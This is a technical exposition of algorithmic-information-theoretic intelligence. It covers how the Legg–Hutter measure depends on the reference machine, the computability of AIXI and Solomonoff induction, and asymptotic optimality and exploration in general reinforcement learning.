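Suppose π gets every third bit right in a prediction task and the others wrong. AIXI with this prior copies π, so it predicts worse than an agent that tosses a coin. AIXI can therefore fail simple prediction tasks while having the highest possible Legg–Hutter score on its own universal machine. If AIXI maximises only the next reward, the threat has no effect and AIXI does learn to predict. Meulemans and colleagues note that a bad prior can also prevent AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour.

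A change of machine harms a predictor less than it harms an agent, because a predictor receives the correct bit whatever it guessed. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained to match one machine's mixture and tested on tasks drawn from another machine's prior. The predictor's average-case guarantee keeps the same form, with constants that depend only on the two machines but can be large. If the change alters complexities by up to ten bits, the bound can multiply the training error by about a million.

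### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Hibbard had already shown in 2008 that one environment can dominate the measure. He designed a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces a chosen environment, while every other environment needs a long string of zeros before its program. An agent's score is then half its reward in the chosen environment, plus an amount we can make as small as we like.

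If that environment is chess, Deep Blue beats the simple predictor of 0000… and 1111… that outscored it in Legg's example. If the environment is an agent's diagonal task, that agent scores almost nothing, while an agent with the sequence built in scores at least one half. The same failure can therefore lower an agent's score by 10^(−300) on one machine and by half the total weight on another.

Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about scores:

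- Whatever machine the measure uses, AIXI built on some other machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum.
- For any particular AIXI, some machine gives it a score near 0 when the maximum is near 1. Nearly all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action ends all reward and any other first action brings full reward forever.
- Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine, because a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate it.

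A high score doesn't show that an agent is complex unless we also know the reference universal machine, and even an incomputable agent can score badly.

They also build a machine on which all agents, simple or complex, get the same score if only the rewards of the first m cycles count. When agents have two actions to choose from, the machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and reverses the agent's action in every cycle where the mask has a 1. All masks are equally probable, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent sends.

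### Every agent is Pareto optimal

An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones. Hutter had already proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Legg's thesis listed that earlier result among the strongest known for a completely general agent.

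If agent B did at least as well as agent A in every environment and better in at least one, the two would choose different actions after some history. An environment can reproduce that history, then give full reward forever if the agent takes A's action and none if it doesn't. A beats B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if A isn't, because its program stores only a finite history and one action.

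An agent that does nothing is therefore Pareto optimal too, so power in this sense requires no complexity. The theorem also weakens some of Legg's comparisons. He argued that an agent with a memory of two cycles scores higher than an agent with a memory of one, because it can use every regularity that the simpler agent can. But for deterministic versions of these agents, the simpler one still scores higher in some environment, and Hibbard's construction gives a machine on which that environment determines the ranking, so the simpler agent comes out ahead.

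Hutter also defined a stricter property, balanced Pareto optimality, which not every agent has. Leike shows that an agent has this property exactly when it has the maximum Legg–Hutter score, so the property also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

### Can we restrict the measure to natural machines?

It is hard to state a rule that excludes these machines, even if nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter consider them unnatural and hope that their results will guide the search for a natural machine.

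Hutter's limit of about 100,000 bits on an interpreter's length doesn't seem to rule out the dogmatic machine. With ε = 0.01, that machine can run ordinary programs with only seven extra bits. An interpreter in the other direction needs only descriptions of the ordinary machine, π and ε, plus a fixed routine. If π always sends 0, both interpreters could easily fit within the limit. Leike and Hutter also object that requiring short interpreters just moves the problem to choosing the machine on which their length is measured.

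Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a universal machine arbitrarily by letting the machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more probable. He looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but none exists. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests using a "Schelling point" machine, one that people can settle on as a common standard, which would keep the constants in its results on induction small. A common standard would also make agents' scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that the resulting ranking is sensible.

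Peter Dayan suggested another remedy to Legg, which was to let agents keep what they learned from one test environment to the next. Intelligent agents could then adapt to the test's reference machine.

### Occam's razor and No Free Lunch

Legg answered the No Free Lunch objection by saying that his measure favours simple environments instead of weighting all of them equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) develops this reply for classification, where an algorithm sees some labelled items and must label the rest. If all labellings are equally probable, the known labels carry no information about the others, so a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence about tomorrow's sky.

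Under Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm gets fewer than half the unseen labels wrong on average when there are two labels and enough items. If all the known labels are 1, the algorithm predicts 1 for the rest. This works because the labelling with only ones is so simple that its share of the prior stays fixed as the number of items grows, while the share of any other labelling that fits the known labels shrinks towards zero. But they call the result "extremely weak", since it guarantees only some improvement on guessing.

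They also point out that unequal weights aren't enough, because all algorithms still perform equally well under some non-uniform distributions. Similarly, the machine with the masks gives more weight to environments with short programs, yet every agent gets the same score on it. Legg's reply therefore works only if the reference machine gives more weight to environments with regularities that an agent can exploit. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't settle this for agents, because they exclude problems in which actions affect later observations, which they consider more complex.

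### Hibbard's alternative measures

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the Legg–Hutter measure because environments with complexity up to 100 determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex. The figure of 100 doesn't hold for every machine, since a machine could require 100 zeros before every program. But Hibbard shows that on any machine, finitely many environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. He argues that favouring short programs makes sense in Solomonoff induction, where the programs are answers, but that in an intelligence test the programs are questions, and longer ones are harder.

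Hibbard's first alternative uses environments whose number of states falls between a lower and an upper limit. The test designer can give larger environments more weight and allow more time in them. But weighting environments of the same size equally can bring back the No Free Lunch problem. If an environment never returns to an earlier state, each reward is independent of everything the agent has seen. Hibbard proves that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. He thinks the physical universe never returns to an earlier state, because of the second law of thermodynamics.

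He therefore proposes writing the environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, with limits on length and numerical actions and observations. Such short programs tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, so agents can learn from experience. A single failure would still have little effect in a large test. With a million equally weighted environments, an agent would lose at most a millionth of the score. The upper limit on length may also exclude the diagonal tasks of very complex agents.

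### Does any theorem link a high score to complexity?

No theorem in Legg's thesis, Hibbard's paper, or Leike and Hutter's paper states how complex an agent must be to score within a given margin of the maximum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* expresses doubt that anyone will prove a nontrivial structural property of the measure that doesn't depend on the measure's specific details.

Counting gives a weak link between an agent's complexity and its score. Only finitely many deterministic agents have a complexity of at most k, and with a discount of 0.9 per cycle, none of them reaches the maximum, because AIXI is incomputable. The best of them therefore falls short by some positive gap, and any deterministic, computable agent that comes closer must have a complexity above k. This argument doesn't give the size of the gap, but the agent with the stored number shows that, with two actions, the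 gap at least halves for roughly every eight bits added to k, once k is large enough to hold the fixed program.

A stronger theorem would have to specify the reference machine or exclude the dogmatic ones. Otherwise, for any margin, however small, the agent that does nothing would score within that margin of the maximum on some reference machine.

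## How far from computable is AIXI itself?

AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score on its own machine, but no program computes its actions. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, prove this for every universal machine. If a program did compute AIXI's actions, we could write an environment that runs the program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows it, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so its expected reward in this environment would fall towards zero. But the environment is computable, so it has some weight w in AIXI's mixture, and it is always consistent with the history. Deviating therefore always has an expected reward of at least w. Once AIXI expects less than w from following the program, it must deviate, which contradicts the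 assumption that the program computes its actions.

This proof shows that AIXI is incomputable, but not how incomputable it is. Leike and Hutter measure this with the arithmetical hierarchy, a scale from mathematical logic.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder than deciding whether it halts on one given input. Suppose we had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always answers the easier question correctly. We could ask it about inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, we would eventually find that input. But if the program halts on every input, we would keep asking forever without being able to confirm it.

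The hierarchy sorts questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate when we write them out. "There is a step at which the program halts" has one such phrase, and "For every input, there is a step at which the program halts" has two. A Σₙ question has n alternating phrases starting with "there is", and a Πₙ question has n starting with "for every". A question we can write in both forms is Δₙ.

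| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Δ₁ (computable) | Does p halt within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ₁ | Does p halt? |
| Δ₂ (limit computable) | Does p halt while q runs forever? |
| Π₂ | Does p halt on every input? |
| Δ₃ | Does p halt on every input while q doesn't? |

Each level in the table includes the ones above it. A problem is "hard" for a level if a program can translate every question at that level into an instance of the problem. The level of a number such as M(x) is the level of the question "is the number greater than q?", where q is any fraction.

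Limit computable quantities are the hardest ones that an ordinary computer can approximate. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since an ideal that nobody can approximate is useless in practice. This is still a weak standard. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that when a program approximates a number from below, each revision is at least as accurate as the last. Limit computability alone does not guarantee this.

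### Where the Solomonoff prior stands

Some programs write a few bits and then run forever without writing more. The Solomonoff prior M counts them, so the probabilities it gives to the next bit being 0 or 1 sum to less than 1. One remedy is to rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1. Another is to count only the programs that write forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, classify all these versions by their computability.

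| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Probability of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ | Δ₂ |
| M, rescaled | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
| Only programs that write forever | Π₂ | Δ₃ |
| Only programs that write forever, rescaled | Δ₃ | Δ₃ |

The first two versions are limit computable, and rescaling M doesn't make its predictions worse. Leike and Hutter give a machine for which the last two versions are not limit computable.

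On that machine, program number n prints a string of n + 1 ones and a zero. It then runs another program on input 0, input 1 and so on, printing another zero each time that program halts. It therefore prints forever exactly when the tested program halts on every input. If it prints forever, it adds 2^(−n−2) to the string's prior probability; otherwise it adds nothing. Leike and Hutter arrange the other programs so that, without this contribution, the string would have the same probability as its mirror image, in which every bit is flipped. An algorithm that computed both probabilities in the limit could therefore determine which programs halt on every input, which no limit computation can do.

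Sterkenburg gives a short argument for why M's predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. Suppose a program could approximate the predicted probabilities from below. It could then build a sequence by repeatedly searching for a continuation after which M gives 0 a probability above 1/2, and adding that continuation followed by a 1. Such a continuation always exists, because M's probability for another 0 rises above 1/2 after enough zeros. Repeating this forever gives a computable sequence in which M infinitely often assigns the actual next bit a probability below 1/2. But on every computable sequence, M's probability for the correct next bit converges to 1, so no such program exists.

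According to *Solomonoff induction*, the diagonal argument against a predictor that is universal for its own class works at every level of the hierarchy.

### Environments that stop responding

AIXI's mixture ξ has the same problem as M, because some of its environments eventually stop producing output. No algorithm can filter out these environments, so a definition of AIXI must specify how to value the rewards they produced before stopping.

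Hutter's original definition, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, fixes a horizon m, adds up the rewards to that point, and multiplies the total by the probability of the whole run. It then lets m grow. The alternative, called recursive, multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching that reward. From the start of a run, and leaving out a scaling factor, the two values are

- iterative: lim(m→∞) Σ(e₁…eₘ) [γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ] · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)
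- recursive: Σ(k) Σ(e₁…eₖ) γₖrₖ · ν(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ), where k runs over all cycles.

If the environment always responds, the two are equal. Suppose instead that action A gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while action B gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without giving any more reward. A reward-maximizing agent should choose A. But under the iterative definition, A has value 0 because no run that starts with A lasts to a distant horizon. The agent therefore chooses B and gives up 99% of the reward.

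The recursive definition is also easier to compute. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead never lowers the sum, and a program can approximate it from below. Dividing this sum by the probability of the history so far gives the value, which is therefore limit computable. Under the iterative definition, looking further ahead adds rewards but also removes runs that have ended, so the total can rise or fall. Finding its limit requires knowing which environments respond forever, just as the stricter versions of the prior require knowing which programs write forever.

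The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it could instead represent ignorance about what happens next, because a hypothesis that stops making predictions might just be incomplete. They study an agent that responds to this ignorance by assuming the worst.

In one of their examples, button 1 always gives a reward of 1. Button 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent presses it, the environment has an even chance of stopping before it gives the reward. The reward in cycle t is discounted by a factor of 2^(−t). If stopping means death, always pressing button 1 is worth 1 and always pressing button 2 is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on, because 1 is the environment's lowest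 reward. Always pressing button 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers button 2.

When rewards can be zero but not negative, the worst possibility is no further reward, which is equivalent to death, so both interpretations give the recursive value. With negative rewards the interpretations differ, and an agent that treats the missing probability as the probability of death may seek death because it ends the losses.

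Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for a wide class of goals, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below. This applies to the Legg–Hutter measure when it includes Hutter's wider class of environments. The measure and AIXI are both incomputable, which *From AGI to ASI* calls the "big crux". But a program can approximate from below both the score of any computable agent and the maximum score, which AIXI reaches. Wyeth and Hutter note that this doesn't directly improve the results on near-optimal versions of AIXI, which only require values to be limit computable. It can help prove that a version of AIXI with limited time and program length converges to AIXI.

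### How hard is the choice of action?

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies agents with finite and infinite horizons by how computable they are. For any fixed finite horizon, AIXI is computable in principle, because a finite table can hold its actions. Leike and Hutter therefore require a single program that takes the horizon as an input.

| Agent | Horizon | Optimal | ε-optimal |
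|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | either | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| Knows its semicomputable environment, recursive | either | Δ₃, Π₂-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI, recursive | either | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI, iterative | finite | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI, iterative | infinite | Δ₄, Π₂-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |

An environment is semicomputable if a program can approximate its probabilities from below, so such an environment may stop responding. The Δ levels are upper bounds for every machine and every environment of the given kind. The hardness results hold for a specially chosen environment or, for AIXI, a specially chosen machine.

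In every row, the upper bound is one level lower for an ε-optimal policy than for an optimal one. This is because an exact choice requires the agent to recognise ties, and determining whether two actions have equal value can be harder than approximating their values.

Even in a known, computable environment, possible ties between actions can prevent any computable policy from always choosing the best one. Suppose the environment displays a program and offers two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 1 with probability one half. Button B has the same probability of reward if the program never halts. If the program halts after s steps, B's probability rises by 2^(−s) if the program printed 1 and falls by 2^(−s) if it printed 0. We can compute B's probability to any precision by running the program for long enough, but no computable policy always picks the better button. For any computable policy,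 some program runs that policy on a display of the program's own code, then makes the policy's choice the worse one by printing 0 if the policy presses B and 1 if it presses A.

If a loss of up to 0.01 is acceptable, we can run the displayed program for seven steps and press either button if it hasn't halted, because B's probability then differs from one half by at most 2^(−8), or about 0.004.

### A choice that no limit computation gets right

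A similar example shows what happens one level higher. The environment displays two programs, p and q, and secretly picks an input: 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. Button A runs p on that input, and button B runs q. If the program halts, the environment gives a reward of 1 and then stops responding. If it never halts, nothing more happens. The value of pressing A is therefore the probability that p halts on the input, and the value of pressing B is the probability that q does.

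Suppose a limit computable policy always chose the better button. Its answer for p and q may change many times but must eventually settle. We can design p so that, on input i, it halts only after finding "B" among the policy's revisions from number i onwards. We design q the same way, but with "A" in place of "B". If the policy settles on A, then q halts on every input, while p runs forever on all large inputs, so B is better. By the same argument, A is better if the policy settles on B. Therefore, no limit computable policy is optimal in this environment.

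Leike and Hutter's own version has only one program, and the second button always gives a reward of 1. An agent that prefers the first button in a tie presses it exactly when the program halts on every input. Their proof depends on this rule for ties, since an agent that always presses the second button is also optimal. The version with two programs works however ties are broken.

If the agent may lose up to 0.01, it can ignore every input above 6, because inputs 0 to 6 have a total probability of 127/128. It then only has to find out whether each of the two programs halts on each of those seven inputs, which is 14 ordinary halting questions. An algorithm can answer all 14 in the limit. The agent then chooses the button that pays on the more probable set of inputs and loses less than 0.008. The choice is limit computable again because it depends on a finite number of halting questions instead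 of an infinite number.

In the general case, the leading action could alternate forever. For example, A's estimated value might stay at 0.5 while B's estimates are 0.502, 0.499, 0.5004 and so on, converging to 0.5. A program can prevent this by keeping its current choice until another action leads by a fixed margin. It then switches only finitely often, and its final choice is within that margin of the best. Small losses accumulate over time, so the margin must be smaller than ε. With a discount of 0.9 per cycle, losing less than 0.001 at each choice keeps the total loss below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter show that the permitted loss can shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate.

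Some goals have no optimal policy, only ε-optimal ones. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent with no discounting earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t, and nothing if it never presses. Waiting one more cycle before pressing always earns more, so no policy is optimal. Pressing in cycle 101 earns within 0.01 of 1, the limit that no policy reaches.

### Does acting make the problem harder than predicting?

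Leike and Hutter state in both papers on AIXI that it is not limit computable, although M's predictions are. This suggests that acting is less computable than predicting. Their proofs are narrower. Under the iterative definition with an infinite horizon, they give a machine on which even ε-optimal AIXI is Π₂-hard, and therefore not limit computable on that machine. Under the recursive definition, they prove only that AIXI is Σ₁-hard on some machine. That doesn't rule out limit computability, since the halting problem is Σ₁-hard and limit computable.

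Proving more about AIXI is harder because its mixture also contains every other environment. Even if two buttons are tied in one environment, the others will usually favour one of them. But we can design a mixture that cancels the other environments' influence by pairing each with a twin in which the two buttons swap roles in that one cycle. The environment with two programs then determines the choice, so exact AIXI isn't limit computable for this mixture under the recursive definition either. This doesn't settle whether the same is true for ordinary machines.

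The comparison with prediction is also uneven, because M outputs a probability and AIXI outputs an action. AIXI's recursive values are limit computable, as M's predictions are, and a predictor that must name the more probable next bit has the same difficulty with ties. Suppose a source displays p and q, then runs one of them, chosen by a coin toss, on a secret input. If the chosen program halts, the source writes 0 for p or 1 for q. Naming the more probable bit is as hard as choosing the better button. Both of AIXI's difficulties therefore have counterparts in prediction, one in naming the more probable bit and the other in the prior that counts only programs that write forever.

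### Would a rational agent be a halting oracle?

According to a well-known argument, perfect rationality is uncomputable. If a perfectly rational agent is asked whether a program halts and gets a larger reward for the right answer, it will answer correctly, because it always takes the better option. This holds for every program, so the agent is a halting oracle.

This argument rules out a computable agent only when the agent must be right about infinitely many programs. For a single program, either an agent that always says yes or one that always says no is right, and both are tiny programs. For a million programs, an agent can look up the answers in a table with a million entries.

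The argument also assumes that the agent knows which answer will be rewarded. AIXI has only its mixture and the history, so it can be wrong. For a predictor, we can bound the number of errors. Suppose Solomonoff's predictor goes through a list of programs, guesses whether each one halts, and sees the right answer after each guess. The number of programs that halt among the first 2^20 determines the first million answers, in the same way as Chaitin's halting axiom. Describing the answers this way takes about 30 bits plus a constant, so the predictor makes at most about 30 errors plus a constant on a million questions. The bound grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so it never guarantees that the errors have ended. Still, the predictor comes close to being a halting oracle without acting on its environment.

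For AIXI, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which the argument succeeds. Half of the weight goes to an environment that offers a choice between two buttons after n ones and a zero. One button then pays 1/2 forever. The other pays 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment never responds again. The environment can do this without deciding in advance whether program n halts, because it can run the program and pay once it stops. An ordinary universal mixture gets a weight of 1/8, which is too little to reverse the choice. The correct button is always better by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of the optimum correctly decides whether each program halts.

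That agent is still limit computable at suitable margins, even though it is a halting oracle. A program can approximate it by starting with the safe button and changing its answer if program n halts.

### Planning with a known model

Exact planning can be impossible even in a small environment that the agent fully understands. Suppose a robot has a finite number of possible states and actions, and knows the probability that each action takes it from one state to another. It has no sensors, so a plan is a list of actions. No program can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above 0.8, as Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003).

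A program can try all plans of length 1, then length 2 and so on. This search finds a good enough plan if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever, because there is always a longer plan to try. The problem remains even with only a few states, because a robot that can't see its state has to track the probability of each one, and those probabilities can take infinitely many values.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains how the result also applies to agents that receive observations and rewards. A robot without sensors is a special case of one with sensors, so planning with sensors is undecidable too. We can also express the goal as a reward given when the agent reaches a state it can never leave. Maximising undiscounted reward over an infinite horizon in a partly observed environment is therefore undecidable in general.

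Madani and colleagues identify two conditions behind these results: the horizon is infinite or has no fixed limit, and the agent has only probabilistic information about its state. Leike and Hutter note that if the agent can see its state, efficient algorithms can find the best plan. If the state is hidden but the number of cycles is fixed, a program can search every plan, though this may take a very long time.

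Madani and colleagues also prove undecidability for discounted rewards. This is compatible with the computable ε-optimal agents in the table. With a discount of 0.9, a program can ignore everything after cycle 44 and still find a plan within 0.01 of the best. But it can't always decide whether the best value is above 0.8. If the value is exactly 0.8, better approximations get closer to 0.8 without ever ruling out a value slightly above it. Without discounting, there is no cycle after which the program can safely ignore rewards.

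In these problems, acting is harder than predicting, even when the agent has the same knowledge for both. Predicting a given plan's chance of success takes finitely many multiplications and additions, but it is undecidable whether any of the infinitely many possible plans is good enough.

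## Can any agent learn to act well in every computable environment?

Some limits on agents have nothing to do with computing power and would remain even if the agent had a halting oracle. In Legg's example, an agent must choose between two unmarked doors before it has seen any data. One door leads to reward forever and the other leads to none, but a second environment swaps them. Whatever improves the agent's chances in one environment therefore worsens them equally in the other.

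To minimize its worst-case expected loss, an agent must choose between the doors by tossing a coin. If the good door gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, the agent then expects a reward of 500,000 over a million cycles, half a million less than an agent that knows which door is which. Theorists call this shortfall regret. Sequence prediction has no comparable problem, because a wrong guess loses only one reward and the predictor still sees the correct bit. On a sequence with a complexity of 50 bits, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 50 rewards, however long the task lasts.

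### Judging an agent from its own history

If regret were the standard, every agent would fail, so theorists use a more lenient one. They ask how well the agent does compared with the best that is still possible after its own history. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this standard. After a history h, let V*(h) be the most that any agent could still expect to earn, and V(h) what this agent can expect. Both are shares of the discounted reward that remains available, since otherwise discounting alone would shrink every gap to zero. In a given class of environments, an agent is

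- strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(h) − V(h) tends to zero in every environment of the class
- weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all cycles so far tends to zero in every environment of the class.

Suppose one button always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the discount is 0.9 per cycle. An agent presses the wrong button in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The gap is at least 0.1 each time, so the agent isn't strongly optimal. But the average gap over the first 1,000 cycles is below 0.01 and keeps falling, so its behaviour here meets the weak standard.

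An agent that chose the wrong door meets both standards, because no later action could earn it more. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could walk into an inescapable "hell" and still count as optimal. They think this is unavoidable when an agent learns in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

### Why exploration can't stop

Even the lenient standard is hard to meet. Suppose button A gives a reward of 0.5 and button B gives none. With a discount of 0.9, an agent about to press B can expect at most 0.45, which is at least 0.05 below the optimal value. A strongly optimal deterministic agent can therefore press B only finitely often. Suppose its last press of B comes before cycle 5,000.

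Consider a second environment that is identical until cycle 5,000. From then on, a single press of B unlocks a reward of 1 in every later cycle. The agent receives the same rewards in both environments, so it keeps pressing A and earning 0.5, although pressing B would be worth 0.9. The gap stays at 0.4, so the agent isn't strongly optimal after all.

This argument also applies to incomputable agents, because a program for the second environment needs only the number 5,000 and a short rule, whereas a program for Legg's diagonal sequence has to contain the agent's program. Lattimore and Hutter prove the result for every computable discount. Under some discounts a single press barely reduces the agent's total reward, so their proof uses runs of presses long enough to reduce it significantly.

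Their abstract states that no agent can be strongly optimal, but they define policies as deterministic. A randomised agent can press B with probability 1/t in cycle t. We measure the gap before the agent makes its random choice, so the gap tends to zero. Yet the agent presses B infinitely often with probability 1, averaging about 14 presses in the first million cycles, so it would find the hidden reward.

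The weak standard leaves more room for exploration. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that meets this standard in all deterministic computable environments when the discount is geometric, meaning that each discount factor is a fixed fraction of the one before. The agent goes through a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In cycle t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t cycles. On average, it explores in only about 150 of the first million cycles.

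The model the agent follows can only move down the list and never passes the true environment, so the agent eventually settles on one model. If it kept losing reward by acting on that model, some long enough burst would eventually happen to follow the optimal plan and expose the error. This could take a very long time. For example, if exposing the error takes one particular sequence of 21 presses on two buttons, the agent needs about two million bursts. At the rate these bursts occur, the number of cycles required has about 900,000 digits.

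### How the discount matters

With a discount of 0.9, about half of the remaining weight falls within the next seven cycles, however long the agent has been running. A reward of 1 that comes only after 100 unrewarded presses is worth less than 0.00003, so missing it hardly matters. The bursts keep getting longer, so they eventually cover every delay short enough to matter.

Now let the discount factor in cycle t be 1/(t(t + 1)). In cycle 1,000, half of the remaining weight falls on cycle 2,000 and later. In cycle 1,000,000, half falls on cycle 2,000,000 and later. The distance the agent looks ahead therefore grows in proportion to its age.

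Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent is even weakly optimal under this discount. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.5 and action B gives 0.25, but pressing B continuously from cycle t to cycle 2t might unlock a reward of 1 forever. If it does, starting such a run has a value of about 0.625, which is more than the 0.5 from A. If the agent keeps attempting these runs, each one takes up half of its life so far, so its average gap can't tend to zero in an environment with no hidden reward. If it eventually stops, it isn't weakly optimal in an environment where the hidden reward becomes available only after its last attempt.

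Leike and Hutter cite a later proof by Lattimore that a discount allows weak optimality if and only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The effective horizon is the stretch of future cycles that holds nearly all the discount's weight. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the positive result fails under Legg's cap on total reward, but the negative results still hold.

### Computable agents fail the weak standard

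No computable agent is weakly optimal over all computable environments, under any discount. A deterministic, computable agent receives no reward on the prediction task built from its own diagonal sequence, although the full reward is always available. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is always 1, so the average gap is also 1.

Lattimore and Hutter use a simpler environment, which runs the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 for any action other than the one the program chooses. They credit the idea to Legg's 2006 paper. The prediction task gives a slightly stronger result because the agent fails even though it doesn't need to explore. The task has no traps or hidden rewards, and it shows the right answer after every guess.

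They left open whether a computable agent with a source of random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. The diagonal sequence for randomised agents shows that no such agent can be. It keeps the agent's chance of being right at about one half or below, so the expected gap stays at about one half or above and the average can't tend to zero.

The agent with the random bursts is incomputable partly because no program can list exactly the computable environments. If the agent only has to handle a smaller class that a program can list, then a program with a source of random numbers can run it. One such class consists of environments with finitely many states, fixed transitions and rational rewards.

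### Why AIXI fails too

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal over all computable environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. His proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over these environments.

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) points out that Bayesian agents can fail even in a finite class of deterministic environments. Suppose button A always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns 99% probability to button B always giving 0, and 1% to B always giving 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying B once is worth 0.99 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.456, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries it. If B always gives 1, the agent misses half the available reward forever.

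With only two hypotheses, a less sceptical prior would solve the problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with infinitely many hypotheses. Button B either never gives a reward or starts to give a reward of 1 in some cycle i. The prior assigns "never" a probability of one half and divides the rest among the possible starting cycles, with earlier ones more probable.

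In this example, trying B at the beginning is worthwhile. But after a failed test in cycle 100, the probability that B never gives a reward is 102/103, and another test is worth at most 0.456, so the agent never tries B again. If B starts to give rewards in cycle 101, the agent keeps receiving 0.5 when it could receive 1. By the same calculation, any failed test from cycle 9 onwards ends its exploration. A different prior would only postpone this, because each failed test rules out more starting cycles and the probability left for the later ones shrinks towards zero.

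A Bayesian agent can therefore fail to explore even without a dogmatic prior like the one that made AIXI copy an arbitrary policy. The agent correctly predicts the results of its own behaviour, since it expects 0.5 from pressing A and gets it. Leike and Hutter state the general rule that AIXI learns the value of its own policy but generally doesn't learn what would happen if it took other actions.

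AIXI does better in classes of environments where mistakes do less lasting harm. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some agent's gap from optimal performance tends to zero after every possible history in a class, the same is true of the Bayesian agent for that class. Prediction tasks form such a class, since no guess prevents the agent from seeing later bits.

### Agents that explore deliberately

Researchers have fixed the Bayesian agent by making it explore more than its expected reward justifies. For comparison, the table includes the agent that explores in random bursts.

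| Agent | What happens to the gap | Environments | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | average tends to zero | deterministic, computable | geometric discount |
| BayesExp | average tends to zero | all computable | grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | expected gap tends to zero | any countable class | none |
| Inq | gap itself tends to zero | all computable | stays bounded |

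Over all computable environments, the diagonal task rules out a computable agent with any of these guarantees.

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in his doctoral thesis, explores when the expected information gain from its most informative plan exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero. Expected information gain is the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to change. In the example with two hypotheses, the odds are 99 to 1 and one press of B would settle which is true, so the expected gain is about 0.08 bits. BayesExp presses B once the threshold is below that. If its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so it explores less and less often.

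Leike and Hutter expect that BayesExp isn't limit computable, because it needs exactly optimal plans. They replace these with nearly optimal ones and obtain a limit computable agent that is still weakly optimal, under a slightly stricter condition on the discount. The predictions of Solomonoff's predictor are also limit computable.

An agent using Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts optimally for it over one effective horizon before drawing again. In the example with two hypotheses, about one draw in a hundred makes the agent press B, and one press shows which hypothesis is true. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the expected gap tends to zero. This doesn't in general imply weak optimality, and they left open whether the agent is weakly optimal,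 but later papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter list it as weakly optimal.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to a plan. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, the agent must take two unrewarded steps to test for a hidden reward. After the first step, it is certain to take the second, even though turning back would be better if there is no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often.

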